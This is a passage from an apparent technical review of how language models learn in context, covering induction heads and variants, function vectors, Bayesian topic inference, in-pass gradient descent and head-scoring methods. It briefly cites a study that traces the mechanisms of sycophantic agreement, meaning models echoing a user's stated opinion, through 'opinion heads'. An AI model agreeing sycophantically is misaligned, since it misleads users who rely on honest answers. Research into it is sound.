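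The translation head, at layer 7, scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, its attention moves through the earlier versions roughly in step with the current one, jumping where the word order differs. It often attends to the right word without directly raising the logit of that word's translation, although its net contribution favours the correct words. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output first. If so, the head locates the word and other components do much of the translating, and it is not obvious that the combination should count as an induction head.

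To test the pattern-matching head, the team wrote lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the digit depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65 per cent of its attention on labels from lines of the same type. An even spread would have put about 25 per cent there. For "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish" and largely skipped "grey bird", which shares a word but belongs to a different category. Its scores on random tokens were also high, 0.69 for copying and 0.94 for prefix matching. (The paper's table places this head at layer 8 and its text at layer 26. The difference matters, because a head at layer 26 works on much more heavily processed input.)

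All three heads passed the team's test for exact copying, so a single head can do both exact and fuzzy copying. But the team picked these heads by hand and didn't remove them to see how the model would do without them, so they provide little evidence of how common such heads are or how much of the token-loss difference comes from them.

### Matching more context

The smallest extension of an induction head is to match more than one token. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on strings from randomly generated artificial languages, with a different language in each context. In a model with eight layers and one head per layer, two successive early heads attended to the previous token, which gave every position information about the two tokens before it. A head in layer 5 then attended to tokens that had followed the current two-token sequence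 earlier in the context. The researchers call this an n-gram head, which matches several tokens exactly and copies what came next.

Besides inspecting attention, they compared the predictions of several systems using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. A large transformer's predictions were 0.21 away from those of a three-token n-gram model and 0.36 away from the true probabilities of the language. They were closest, at 0.16, to those of a small network that received only n-gram statistics as input and learned how to weight them. This fits rather well with the idea that the transformer computes something like a smoothed n-gram count.

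Akyürek and colleagues added heads instead of removing them, building fixed n-gram heads into language models with 340 million parameters. In a Llama-style transformer, perplexity on ordinary text fell from 16.96 to 15.82, a drop in loss of about 0.07 nats. In a recurrent model, heads that matched one token lowered perplexity by 0.7 per cent, and a mixture matching one, two and three tokens lowered it by 2.6 per cent. Longer matches are evidently useful, and models of this size don't learn to use them fully on their own. The experiment doesn't measure how much n-gram heads contribute in models that develop them unaided.

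Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, studied a harder case in pretrained models. They built sequences from chunks that contain the same random tokens in different orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". The token after "c" may be "a" or "b", depending on the chunk, so attending to everything that followed "c" earlier is not enough to predict the next token. In a further version, the chunks formed larger chunks with a predictable order.

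The Qwen2.5 models tested, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, all learned to predict these sequences from context. The heads that passed the usual test on repeated random tokens included two types. Static heads, mostly in earlier layers, attended more or less indiscriminately to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Adaptive heads, in later layers, increasingly attended to those from the right kind of chunk as the sequence went on. An adaptive head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model behaved similarly on English text. After a passage about the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, it favoured "Antonio" when the text mentioned the Alamo again and reached the word "San". A static head attended about equally to both cities.

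The paper then ablated all the induction heads, removing their contribution by setting their outputs to zero while the model ran. Accuracy fell to chance in the 0.5B and 1.5B models. The 3B model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. This is strong evidence that induction heads are necessary for the task in the two smaller models. Something else evidently helps in the 3B model, and three sizes are too few to tell whether that trend continues.

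Adaptive heads depend on other heads for information about which chunk they are in. Saanum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of each head. For some heads, which they call context-matching heads, the classifiers could detect with over 90 per cent accuracy whether the current chunk was the same as the previous one. One of these heads, in layer 13 of the 1.5B model, attends to the previous token. When the researchers removed it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token but almost completely lost the ability to select those from the right chunk. Presumably other previous-token heads were still supplying the basic match. Saanum and colleagues conclude that induction heads may offer a "unifying account" of how models learn patterns from context, though they doubt whether the circuit can learn abstract relations from a few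 examples. Every answer in the synthetic task is also a token that has already followed the current one, so the results extend exact copying to richer contexts but don't establish that the same heads copy by meaning.

### Copying words, roles and relations

A translation often has a different number of tokens from the original. French "pommes de terre" becomes English "potatoes", so a head that copies one token at a time soon gets out of step with the original. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, proposed that models have a second set of heads that copy whole words. The name comes from the psychology of reading, in which one route turns letters into sounds and another goes straight to a word's meaning. One patient whose brain injury had damaged the first route read "canary" as "parrot", a word with a related meaning but a different sound.

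To find such heads, the researchers wrote prompts with a run of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompts then repeated the random tokens and the "w". The researchers also ran the model on a corrupted prompt whose first half contained different tokens. During this run, they replaced one head's output at the position just before the second "w" with its output from the original prompt, and measured how much more likely "ax" became one step later. A head that raises the probability of the token after next is probably carrying information about the whole word. The largest effect was at least three times smaller when unrelated tokens replaced the word, so the heads do not simply copy lists. The researchers identified token induction heads in a similar way, using random tokens and measuring the effect on the next token.

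The two rankings had few top heads in common. Their scores were negatively correlated in Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. Token heads attended to the next token to be copied, while concept heads tended to attend to the last token of the next word. Concept heads appear to write a meaning that later components can express in any language. When researchers moved the concept heads' output from a Spanish–Italian translation of "child" into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese, Llama-2-7b answered with the Chinese word for "child".

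The study's most informative experiments are its ablations, which replaced the output of the highest-ranked heads with its average over random documents. The models were given lists of ten words, each followed by a second list of their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. In Llama-2-7b, removing token heads stopped the model from copying lists of nonsense tokens but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. Removing concept heads damaged those three tasks but not the copying of nonsense tokens. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, since it can copy them by spelling or by meaning. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. Llama-3-8b, under the same ablation, rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

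The separation is cleaner in some models than in others. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also hurt the copying of nonsense, and in Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of head may be "somewhat fused" in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. Each model also has a few heads that rank high as both token heads and concept heads. The separation was weaker when the tests used only single-token words, so token heads may help with meaning when a word is a single token. Even so, the double dissociation in the Llama models is hard to reconcile with the idea that one set of heads does both exact and fuzzy copying.

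Symbolic induction heads are further removed from tokens. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two short sequences that followed the pattern ABA or ABB and asked it to complete a third. All three used different random tokens, so matching tokens across examples could not reveal the pattern. The model was right 95 per cent of the time. The authors describe a process in three stages:

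- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare tokens within an example and record the role each one plays, such as "same as the first".
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, attend to the last item of each completed example and write a prediction of the next role.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, look up which token has that role in the current example and promote it.

Yang and colleagues tested this by moving activations between prompts in which the same token played different roles. They also removed the highest-scoring heads of each type one after another, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed low-scoring heads from the same layers as a control, the probability reached zero only after almost all the heads in the model were gone. Across heads, the symbolic induction score correlated at only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score,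 but at 0.82 with the function-vector score. A low correlation doesn't exclude a few shared heads, but Yang and colleagues seem justified in treating symbolic induction heads and standard induction heads as largely different groups. They also found that the supposedly abstract outputs retained some information about the actual tokens, so the symbols are only approximate.

Semantic induction heads have the weakest claim to the name. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked in InternLM2-1.8B for heads that attend to one word and promote a related word from the context. While attending to "pen", for instance, such a head might promote "nice", which modifies it, or "writing", which is its use. For each of seven semantic relations, between 5 and 15 heads had raised scores. Unlike induction heads, these heads do not need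 to find an earlier occurrence of the current context, and they do not copy what followed it.

The evidence for what these heads contribute is also indirect. Ren and colleagues trained a second model, in which some of the heads strengthened at about the stage when the model began to answer few-shot tasks correctly. They infer that the heads play a crucial role, but they did not test this by removing any, and many other things change in a model at that stage. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds another variant, "deduction heads", which climb a tree by one level per layer.

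### How to count mechanisms

"One mechanism" could mean that the same heads do exact and fuzzy copying, that different heads run the same algorithm on different features, or that various components all play the same role of using earlier text to predict later text. Evidence for one reading does not necessarily support the others. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) shows that a different component can fill the role of induction heads. When models with 1.7 billion parameters had a separate copying module, the rest of the network contained 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of that size, and the models copied random sequences better.

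Defining induction heads by their role makes the 2022 claim almost impossible to refute. Any attention head scores earlier positions against the current one and writes some function of their contents. If every such score counts as a similarity and every such function counts as fuzzy copying, then every attention head is an induction head, and the claim that induction heads are involved in all in-context learning is true by definition.

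Şahin and colleagues found that 31.7 per cent of positions in their training text were copyable when they required identical tokens. The share rose to 52.5 per cent when they also accepted pairs in which both tokens resembled the earlier ones, with a cosine similarity above 0.3 between their input embeddings. (The word "National" with and without a leading space has a similarity of 0.84.) Their definition is useful because it specifies a space and a threshold before looking at the results. However, it is only a rough guide to what heads in later layers treat as similar, because those heads compare vectors that many layers have already changed.

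A claim about fuzzy copying stays testable if one finds the heads using exact copying and then asks three things about a proposed fuzzy case:

1. **Shared heads.** Do the heads that matter for exact copying also matter for the fuzzy task, more often than chance would predict? In a model with 1,024 heads, two random sets of 32 have one head in common on average.
2. **Shared circuit.** Do they rely on the same earlier components, such as the previous-token heads, and promote what they attend to?
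3. **Joint failure.** Does ablating heads chosen for exact copying damage the fuzzy task, and clearly more than ablating as many other heads from the same layers?

A head can fit a loose definition of fuzzy copying without passing the tests for an induction head. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined "opinion heads", which respond when a user's stated opinion names an answer. These would fit such a definition, since they use something earlier in the prompt to steer the answer. But when the researchers scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on repeated random tokens, seven passed both the prefix-matching and copying tests, and none of the top ten opinion heads was among them.

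The variants do not all come out the same way:

| Variant | Same heads as exact copying? | Same circuit? | Joint failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and pattern-matching heads of 2022 | Yes, in chosen examples | Not traced | Not tested |
| N-gram heads | Not compared | Yes, with more previous-token heads | Not tested |
| Adaptive induction heads | Yes | Yes, with context-matching heads added | Yes |
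| Concept induction heads | Mostly not | In part; they attend to the ends of words | Mostly not in Llama models, partly in Pythia |
| Symbolic induction heads | Mostly not | No, there are three stages | Not tested |
| Semantic induction heads | Unclear | No match with an earlier context needed | Not tested |

Heads that match a longer or more complicated context look like the original mechanism with extra inputs, but heads that copy meanings or roles look like different components, at least in the better-trained models. If removing heads makes different kinds of copying fail together, that is somewhat weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than separate failure is for distinct ones, because removing many heads can damage a model in unrelated ways. Separate failure can also mislead if spare heads take over when the usual ones are removed.

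### Is one algorithm one mechanism?

Defenders of the 2022 claim can object that this criterion counts components when it should count algorithms. If a program has two copies of a sorting routine, one for names and one for dates, deleting either leaves the other working, but the program still sorts in only one way. Olsson and colleagues describe induction similarly, as a nearest-neighbour algorithm that produces more complex behaviour when it works on more abstract features. They say their comparison is "not a metaphor or a blurring of the definition", because the heads in their examples do both literal copying and the more complex behaviour.

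The soft-matching formula supports this view, since it yields exact copying when β is large. Training evidence from OLMo-2-7b also gives some support, as some of the strongest concept heads had high token-copying scores before they specialised, though Feucht and colleagues saw no such clear pattern in Pythia. However, concept heads still formed when Şahin and colleagues trained models without the loss on copyable positions, so these heads do not seem to need strong pressure towards exact copying.

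The objection is reasonable as a claim about the kind of computation involved, and it can be tested. If concept heads run the induction algorithm, changing the meaning of what comes before a word should change whether the heads attend to that word, and the heads should promote the content they attend to. Semantic induction heads already fail such a test, because they promote a related word rather than the one they attend to. Symbolic induction heads could pass only if the retrieval heads count as part of the copying step.

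But not all the evidence for the narrow claim supports this broader one. Olsson and colleagues used exact copying to identify the heads they tracked through training and removed from small models. If the mechanism includes other heads that run the same algorithm, those experiments did not measure their contribution. The broader claim also explains less. To predict "birds" from "owl", a model must first represent the two as related, which is probably most of the difficulty. The static and adaptive heads in Qwen2.5 illustrate this on a small scale. Both attend to tokens that followed the current one earlier in the text, but the adaptive heads do better because they use information from other heads about which context they are in.

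## Accounts that do not rest on copying, and what each predicts

Several accounts of in-context learning do not involve copying. In one, attention heads condense worked examples into a vector that identifies the task. In another, in-context learning is Bayesian inference about what kind of text the model has been given. In a third, it is a small learning algorithm that runs inside the forward pass, the single run of the model from input to output.

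### Function vectors

Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model can answer "Yellow", a word that does not appear in the prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that this happens in two steps. Early layers turn the examples S into a vector θ that represents the rule, and later layers apply the rule to the query x without going back to the examples:

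T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S)

Here T is the whole model, A is the computation in the early layers, and f is the computation in the later layers. To test this, the team ran each model on examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and saved the vector at the final arrow from an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on the real query without any examples and replaced the vector at the arrow with the saved one. On 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, this preserved 80 to 90 per cent of ordinary few-shot accuracy, whereas the query alone reached only 10 to 20 per cent.

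A second test kept the examples in the prompt but inserted a vector from a different task. When the examples changed verbs to the past tense and the vector came from examples of "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. For tasks like these, the later layers evidently make little direct use of the examples.

The saved vector contains everything the final position has collected by that layer, so it doesn't show which components supplied the information. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced much of it to a few attention heads. They selected the heads whose average output on a task did most to restore the correct answer in a prompt with shuffled answers. In GPT-J, they used 10 of the model's 448 heads. The function vector for task t is the sum of these heads' average outputs at the last token:

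v_t = Σ_{a ∈ A} ā_t

where A is now the set of selected heads and ā_t is the average output of head a over prompts for the task. The team added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network.

Without examples, GPT-J answered 5.5 per cent of queries correctly, and adding the vector raised this to 57.5 per cent. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8 to 84 per cent. These figures include only queries that the model could answer after ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. The vector also worked in prose. After "When I think of x, I usually", GPT-J produced the opposite of x within five tokens 61 per cent of the time with the antonym vector, and never without it.

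The heads that produce function vectors attend mainly to the answers in the examples, but their output is more than a list of likely answers. Todd and colleagues constructed a second antonym vector that promoted the same top 100 tokens as the original, but its accuracy was 4.8 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for the original. Function vectors also lose most of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that the layers after the point of insertion have to carry out the task.

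This is good evidence that models can answer few-shot prompts without copying the answer, but much weaker evidence about the token-loss difference. The tasks are mostly short lists of word pairs, which are rare in ordinary text. An inserted vector also works in prose, but that doesn't show that models construct such vectors from prose. In models above 345 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than ablating FV heads did, though the gap was smaller in larger models.

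### How examples add up, and whether the format matters

A vector from ten examples might reflect some joint reading of all ten, or it might simply add up what each of them shows. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested this by masking attention so that the final position could see only one example and the query. This gave a separate vector v_i for each example. The vector from the full prompt was close to a weighted sum:

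v ≈ Σ_i w_i v_i

The average cosine similarity between the reconstructed vector and the original was at least 0.925, although the team fitted the weights to each example's position in the prompt, not its content. Vectors for the same task presumably resemble one another anyway, so it is more convincing that the reconstructed vector had most of the original's effect when the team inserted it into prompts without examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had already conjectured that task vectors are linear combinations of the examples. In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of prediction confidence, the direction of Llama-2-7B's function vectors changed less and less as the number of examples rose from 4 to 10.

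Some examples identify the task more clearly than others. The pair "put: put" fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word", whereas "go: went" fits only the first. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts with two ambiguous examples for every clear one, and FV heads gave extra attention to the clear ones. In one set of ten-example prompts about the past tense, the clear examples received 61 per cent of the attention on examples when the examples could attend to one another, and 32 per cent when the team prevented this. A simple sum therefore describes the final step reasonably well, but its weights depend on what the model has already computed from the other examples.

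Whether the vectors still work in a new format depends on what changes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested eight wordings for each of 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its vectors were differences between the average residual stream with and without examples, not sums of head outputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the antonym vector was 74 per cent accurate both with its own wording and with others, but accuracy for English to Spanish fell from 83 per cent to 66 per cent with other wordings. These results are from the best layer and strength, so they somewhat overstate how well the vectors work.

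Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, made a larger change, from open-ended to multiple-choice questions, and found that the two formats gave nearly orthogonal function vectors for the same relation. When they steered Llama-3.1-70B towards the opposite of "salty", an antonym vector from English prompts promoted "sweet", one from French prompts promoted pieces of French words, and one from multiple-choice prompts mainly promoted an opening bracket. The two studies are compatible, because the answers to Nadaf's prompts were all words, whereas the answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter. A function vector seems to represent something like "give the opposite, in this form".

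Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent a relation abstractly, meaning that their outputs for the same relation are similar in every format. At most one of the top ten such heads was also among the top ten that make the model perform the task. The sum of the abstract heads' outputs could strengthen the model's performance of a task that the prompt already illustrated, but it could not make the model perform a task when the prompt had no examples.

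### Bayesian inference about a hidden topic

The Bayesian account starts from the text. Documents differ in subject, style and format, and a model that can infer these from the opening will predict the rest better. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe the ideal prediction as an average over possible "concepts", weighted by how probable each one is given the text so far. When there is a finite list of concepts θ, this becomes a sum, the form that *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) uses:

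P(next | context) = Σ_θ P(next | context, θ) P(θ | context)

Suppose a text is equally likely to be about gardening or sailing, and each topic has its own list of 10,000 typical words. In a gardening text, each word comes from the gardening list with probability 0.8 and from the sailing list with probability 0.2, independently of the other words. A sailing text reverses the two probabilities. All words on a list are equally likely. In a short text hardly any word occurs twice, so copying hardly helps to predict the next word.

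If the first word is "trowel", the probability that the text is about gardening rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The next word now comes from the gardening list with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, up from 0.5. "Compost" has become more likely although it has not appeared. Averaged over all possible texts, the loss falls as follows:

| Words seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Topic known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
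| Average loss in nats | 9.90 | 9.84 | 9.80 | 9.75 | 9.72 | 9.71 |

Each further gardening word multiplies the odds in favour of gardening by four, and each sailing word divides them by four. After eight gardening words and two sailing words, the odds are 4,096 to 1. Word order does not affect these odds, so scrambling the text would preserve the whole gain, whereas it would remove most of what an induction head contributes.

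Topic inference can reduce loss only by a limited amount, however. The extra loss from not knowing the topic, summed over all positions, cannot exceed the topic's entropy. For two equally likely topics, that limit is 0.69 nats for the entire text, and in the example most of the extra loss occurs within the first few words. So inferring which of two topics applies cannot explain why loss falls by 0.4 nats between tokens 50 and 500.

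We can estimate how rich the hidden information would have to be. Suppose that inferring it accounted for the whole 0.4 nats in an ideal predictor, and that words were independent once it was known. The extra loss from not knowing it would then be at least 0.4 nats at token 50, and no smaller at any earlier token. That adds up to at least 20 nats over the first 50 tokens, which is the entropy of almost 500 million equally likely possibilities, or of 29 independent yes-or-no features. Subject, author, style, setting and the characters' names could well supply that much. But a name such as Dursley is an odd thing to count as part of a text's topic, and a model could learn the same thing by copying the name.

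Few-shot prompts pose a further problem for the Bayesian account, because they don't look like ordinary documents. Biographies rarely jump from "Albert Einstein was German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". Xie and colleagues asked when a predictor trained on ordinary documents would still identify the right concept θ\*. They write the likelihood of the prompt under a wrong concept θ, relative to θ\*, as

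exp(n r_n(θ))

where n is the number of examples and r_n is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r_n approaches a negative number, the wrong concept's share shrinks exponentially. They prove that this happens if each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. Longer examples help, because the inputs carry information as well as the answers.

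The team then trained small models on artificial documents from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly between unseen states and emits a token at each one. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning disappeared when the training data contained only one concept or consisted of random transitions, and the models failed on prompts from concepts they had not seen in training. Larger transformers did better even at equal training loss. With the smallest vocabulary, going from 12 to 16 layers raised accuracy from 81 to 85 per cent, while the loss on held-out text stayed at 1.33 nats.

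LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with no attention heads, did even better, at 96 per cent. This kind of in-context learning therefore doesn't require induction heads, although recurrent networks may be particularly well suited to data from hidden Markov models.

The account is harder to apply to real language models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) formalises it for large models, which learn concepts in pretraining that the prompt then evokes. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) states that such theories require the task to already have some probability under the pretraining mixture. One can check this in an artificial dataset, but nobody can list the concepts or their prior probabilities for a model trained on trillions of tokens, and a broad enough list would fit almost any behaviour.

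### A gradient step in one attention layer

Ordinary training improves a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. A forward pass does not change the model's weights, but it could in principle perform gradient descent on a much smaller predictor that exists only in the activations.

The standard construction uses linear regression. Each example is a pair (x_i, y_i) with y_i = wᵀx_i, and the task is to predict y for a new input x_{n+1} without knowing w. Start from a guess of w = 0 and measure the error as ½ Σ (wᵀx_i − y_i)². The gradient at zero is −Σ y_i x_i, so one step of size η gives w = η Σ y_i x_i, and the prediction is

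ŷ_{n+1} = η Σ_i y_i (x_iᵀ x_{n+1})

A linear attention head, which uses the match between query and key directly as a weight instead of converting the matches into shares, can compute this rule exactly. Its keys are the inputs x_i, its values are the answers y_i, and its query is x_{n+1}. Suppose the examples are x = (1, 0) with answer 2 and x = (0, 1) with answer −1, and the new input is (3, 1). With η = 1, the head outputs 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. This is the right answer for w = (2, −1), and it does not appear in any of the examples. According to the theoretical work that Wang and colleagues review, this rule is also the best that a single layer of linear attention can do in this setting.

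Real language models use softmax attention, in which the attention weights are positive and sum to one. No such weighted average of 2 and −1 can equal 5, for example, although later layers could rescale the result. More importantly, the theorists typically train their models from scratch on regression problems, where the quantity to learn is a known list of numbers. Hendel and colleagues point out that for language tasks, it is not at all clear what the corresponding set of possible rules would be, but they mention one study that found evidence for a connection to gradient descent in language models on classification tasks.

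Wang and colleagues object more specifically to how the regression rule weights examples. The rule gives each example the weight x_iᵀx_{n+1}, which depends on how similar its input is to the new one, whereas FV heads attend more to examples that make the task clear. When the researchers changed the information about the examples that reached the final position's attention query, the heads shifted attention towards ambiguous examples. Changing the query word mostly altered the total attention the examples received. Tasks involving capitalisation were an exception, and the experiment covered only FV heads, so other heads could still weight examples by similarity.

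The regression rule is also closer to copying than its name suggests. It retrieves earlier answers and weights them by how similar their inputs are to the current one, which is close to the nearest-neighbour version of induction that Olsson and colleagues proposed. In running text, x_i and y_i occupy different positions, so a head in an earlier layer would first have to carry information about x_i to the position of y_i, as a previous-token head does in the induction circuit. A model that applied the regression rule to text could therefore use much the same circuit.

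### Which accounts compete

Bayesian inference specifies which predictions a model should make from a given context, but not which components compute them. Copying heads may be among those components. Suppose the hidden information is a table of which tokens tend to follow which in this particular text. With a standard prior that treats every possible successor as if it had already occurred α times, the Bayesian prediction after token A is

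P(B | A) = (n_AB + α) / (n_A + αV)

where n_AB is how often B has followed A, n_A is how often any token has followed A, and V is the size of the vocabulary. If two of A's three successors were B, V is 10 and α is 0.1, the prediction is 2.1/4 = 0.525. Now take an induction head that divides its attention equally between the three successors and the marker at the start of the text. As in the construction by D'Angelo and colleagues, the marker's share spreads evenly over the vocabulary. B then gets two quarters plus a tenth of the remaining quarter, which is also 0.525. In this case the induction head carries out the Bayesian inference, and it makes no sense to ask which of the two explains the gain.

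The gardening example requires a different circuit. A head could attend evenly to all earlier words and average their information about the topic, and later layers could combine this average with the number of words seen. Such a head does not need to find an earlier occurrence of the current word. The narrower claim of topic inference is therefore the one that competes with induction heads as an explanation for part of the token-loss difference.

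Function vectors can also fit into a Bayesian account. In that account, each example multiplies the odds between tasks by some factor, so the logarithms of these factors add up, and an ambiguous example adds nothing. The weighted sum that Wang and colleagues found resembles this, though an attention head averages its inputs rather than adding them. The resemblance also doesn't show that the vectors encode probabilities.

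The function vector (FV) and induction head accounts compete because each attributes in-context learning to particular heads, but the two kinds of head are related. Yin and Steinhardt found that FV heads typically had induction scores around the 90th to 95th percentile, and that many had been strong induction heads earlier in training. They conjecture that induction heads are an early form of FV heads. If so, preventing a model from learning to copy might also weaken its function vectors. However, some FV heads never had high induction scores.

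### Predictions

A test could ablate heads chosen for exact copying but spare the top FV heads. If the token-loss difference then fell sharply, that would count against function vectors and topic inference as the main source of the difference. The result would be less informative about exact copying, because induction heads can matter even where the answer is not available to copy. In *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) gave a model one sentence as text and as speech, then asked it to read out a second sentence that shared no words with the first. The example clearly helped, but ablating the top induction heads removed the model's in-context learning entirely. The heads may have been reproducing the alternation of text and speech, or pieces of sound smaller than words.

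A gain at non-copyable positions would show only that exact copying does not explain all in-context learning. Telling the other accounts apart requires checking which tokens gain. Topic inference should help with many words that fit the subject, even in scrambled text, whereas function vectors should help mainly where a text repeats an operation, as glossaries and tables do.

Comparing models of different sizes is also a weak test, because the token-loss difference can stay near 0.4 nats even if the mechanism behind it changes as models get larger.

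In the table, "gain" means the token-loss difference, and "training without copying" means training that does not reward exact copying. Cells in the same column with the same letter contain essentially the same prediction.

| Account | Gain at non-copyable positions | Ablating induction heads, sparing FV heads | Training without copying | Growth of its contribution with model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
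| Exact copying | None, or a slight loss from wrong copies | Most of the gain disappears | Most of the gain disappears | Little |
| Fuzzy copying | Yes, where earlier passages are similar (a) | Large effect if the same heads or wiring do the work, otherwise small (b) | Gain survives if fuzzy matching can develop without exact copying | Yes, as the model represents similarity better (e) |
| Function vectors | Yes, where the text repeats a task | Small effect (c) | Gain survives, unless FV heads must first be induction heads | Yes (e) |
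| Topic inference | Yes, on many words that fit the topic | Small effect (c) | Gain survives (d) | Yes, until the model nears the ideal prediction (e) |
| In-pass learning | Yes, where earlier pairs have similar inputs (a) | Large effect if the same heads or wiring do the work, otherwise small (b) | Gain survives if the text still contains related pairs (d) | Yes, if further layers add further steps (e) |

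## Finding the heads: scores and what they cannot show

Testing several of these predictions requires ablating one kind of head while sparing another, so an experimenter needs a list of each kind. A model with 7 billion parameters may have a thousand heads, too many to examine by hand. Researchers therefore score every head on standard prompts and work with those that score highest.

### The prefix-matching score

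The usual score for induction heads measures attention on repeated random tokens. Take s random tokens followed by the same tokens again, without the last one. Şahin and colleagues write the score of head h as

PM(h) = 1/(s−1) · Σ_{i=1}^{s−1} A_h(s+i, i+1)

where A_h(j, k) is the share of attention that the head gives to position k from position j. Position s+i contains the same token as position i, so an induction head should attend to position i+1.

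Suppose the random tokens are "lamp", "seven", "moss" and "tin", and a head has the attention shares below. Each row sums to one, and only the bold entries count towards the score.

| Attending from | 1 lamp | 2 seven | 3 moss | 4 tin | 5 lamp | 6 seven | 7 moss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 lamp | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | – | – |
| 6 seven | 0.10 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | – |
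| 7 moss | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.50** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The score is (0.70 + 0.60 + 0.50)/3 = 0.60. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the three targets 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7, so the chance level is their average, 0.17. The chance level falls as the sequence gets longer, to about 0.014 for 50 tokens repeated once. A score of 0.17, which is only chance in the short example, would be about twelve times chance in the longer one.

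The entries one place to the left of the bold ones measure attention to the earlier copy of the current token, and they average 0.07 here. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses them for a separate score, which it calls "anti-induction". The name is unfortunate because other researchers use it for heads that suppress copying.

### Scores for copying and for function vectors

The other half of the definition of an induction head is copying. If o is the head's output and u_v is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of token v, the head's direct effect on that logit is u_v · o. Olsson and colleagues subtract the mean effect, set negative values to zero, and compare the rise for the attended token with the rise for all the tokens in the sample. They say that this ratio ρ runs from 0, when the head raises only other tokens, to 0.5, when it raises only the attended one. They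 rescale it to run from −1 to 1:

copying score = 4ρ − 1

Because this calculation discards negative values, it doesn't measure how far a head lowers a logit. A head that strongly suppresses the token it attends to gets the same score, −1, as a head that only promotes unrelated tokens.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* uses a version without this problem:

z = (u_t · o − μ) / σ

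Here t is the correct next token on a repeated random sequence, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's effect on 512 random tokens that are not in the sequence. The score expected by chance is zero, and a negative score means the head lowers the correct token relative to the others. But dividing by σ removes the size of the head's output from the score, so a head with a tiny effect on the model can score as high as one with a large effect.

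The FV score puts a number on the test that Todd and colleagues used to select heads. Yin and Steinhardt define it as the change in the probability of the correct answer y when ā_t, the average output of head a on task t, replaces the head's output on a prompt p̃ with shuffled answers:

FV(a) = f(p̃ | a := ā_t)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.13, the score on that prompt is 0.03. Yin and Steinhardt average this score over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. An FV score is a change in probability, while a prefix-matching score is a share of attention, so one can compare a head's rank on the two scores but not the scores themselves.

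### Choices that decide which heads qualify

On ordinary text, a head might attend to an earlier word merely because that word would fit well in the next position. Random tokens rule out this explanation, because no token fits better than another. But the test is sensitive to details. Feucht and colleagues drew their random tokens from shuffled documents to avoid tokens that the model had hardly seen in training. Olsson and colleagues mistakenly left the start marker out of their copying test, and they note that without one, some heads that match prefixes on real text get anomalously low scores.

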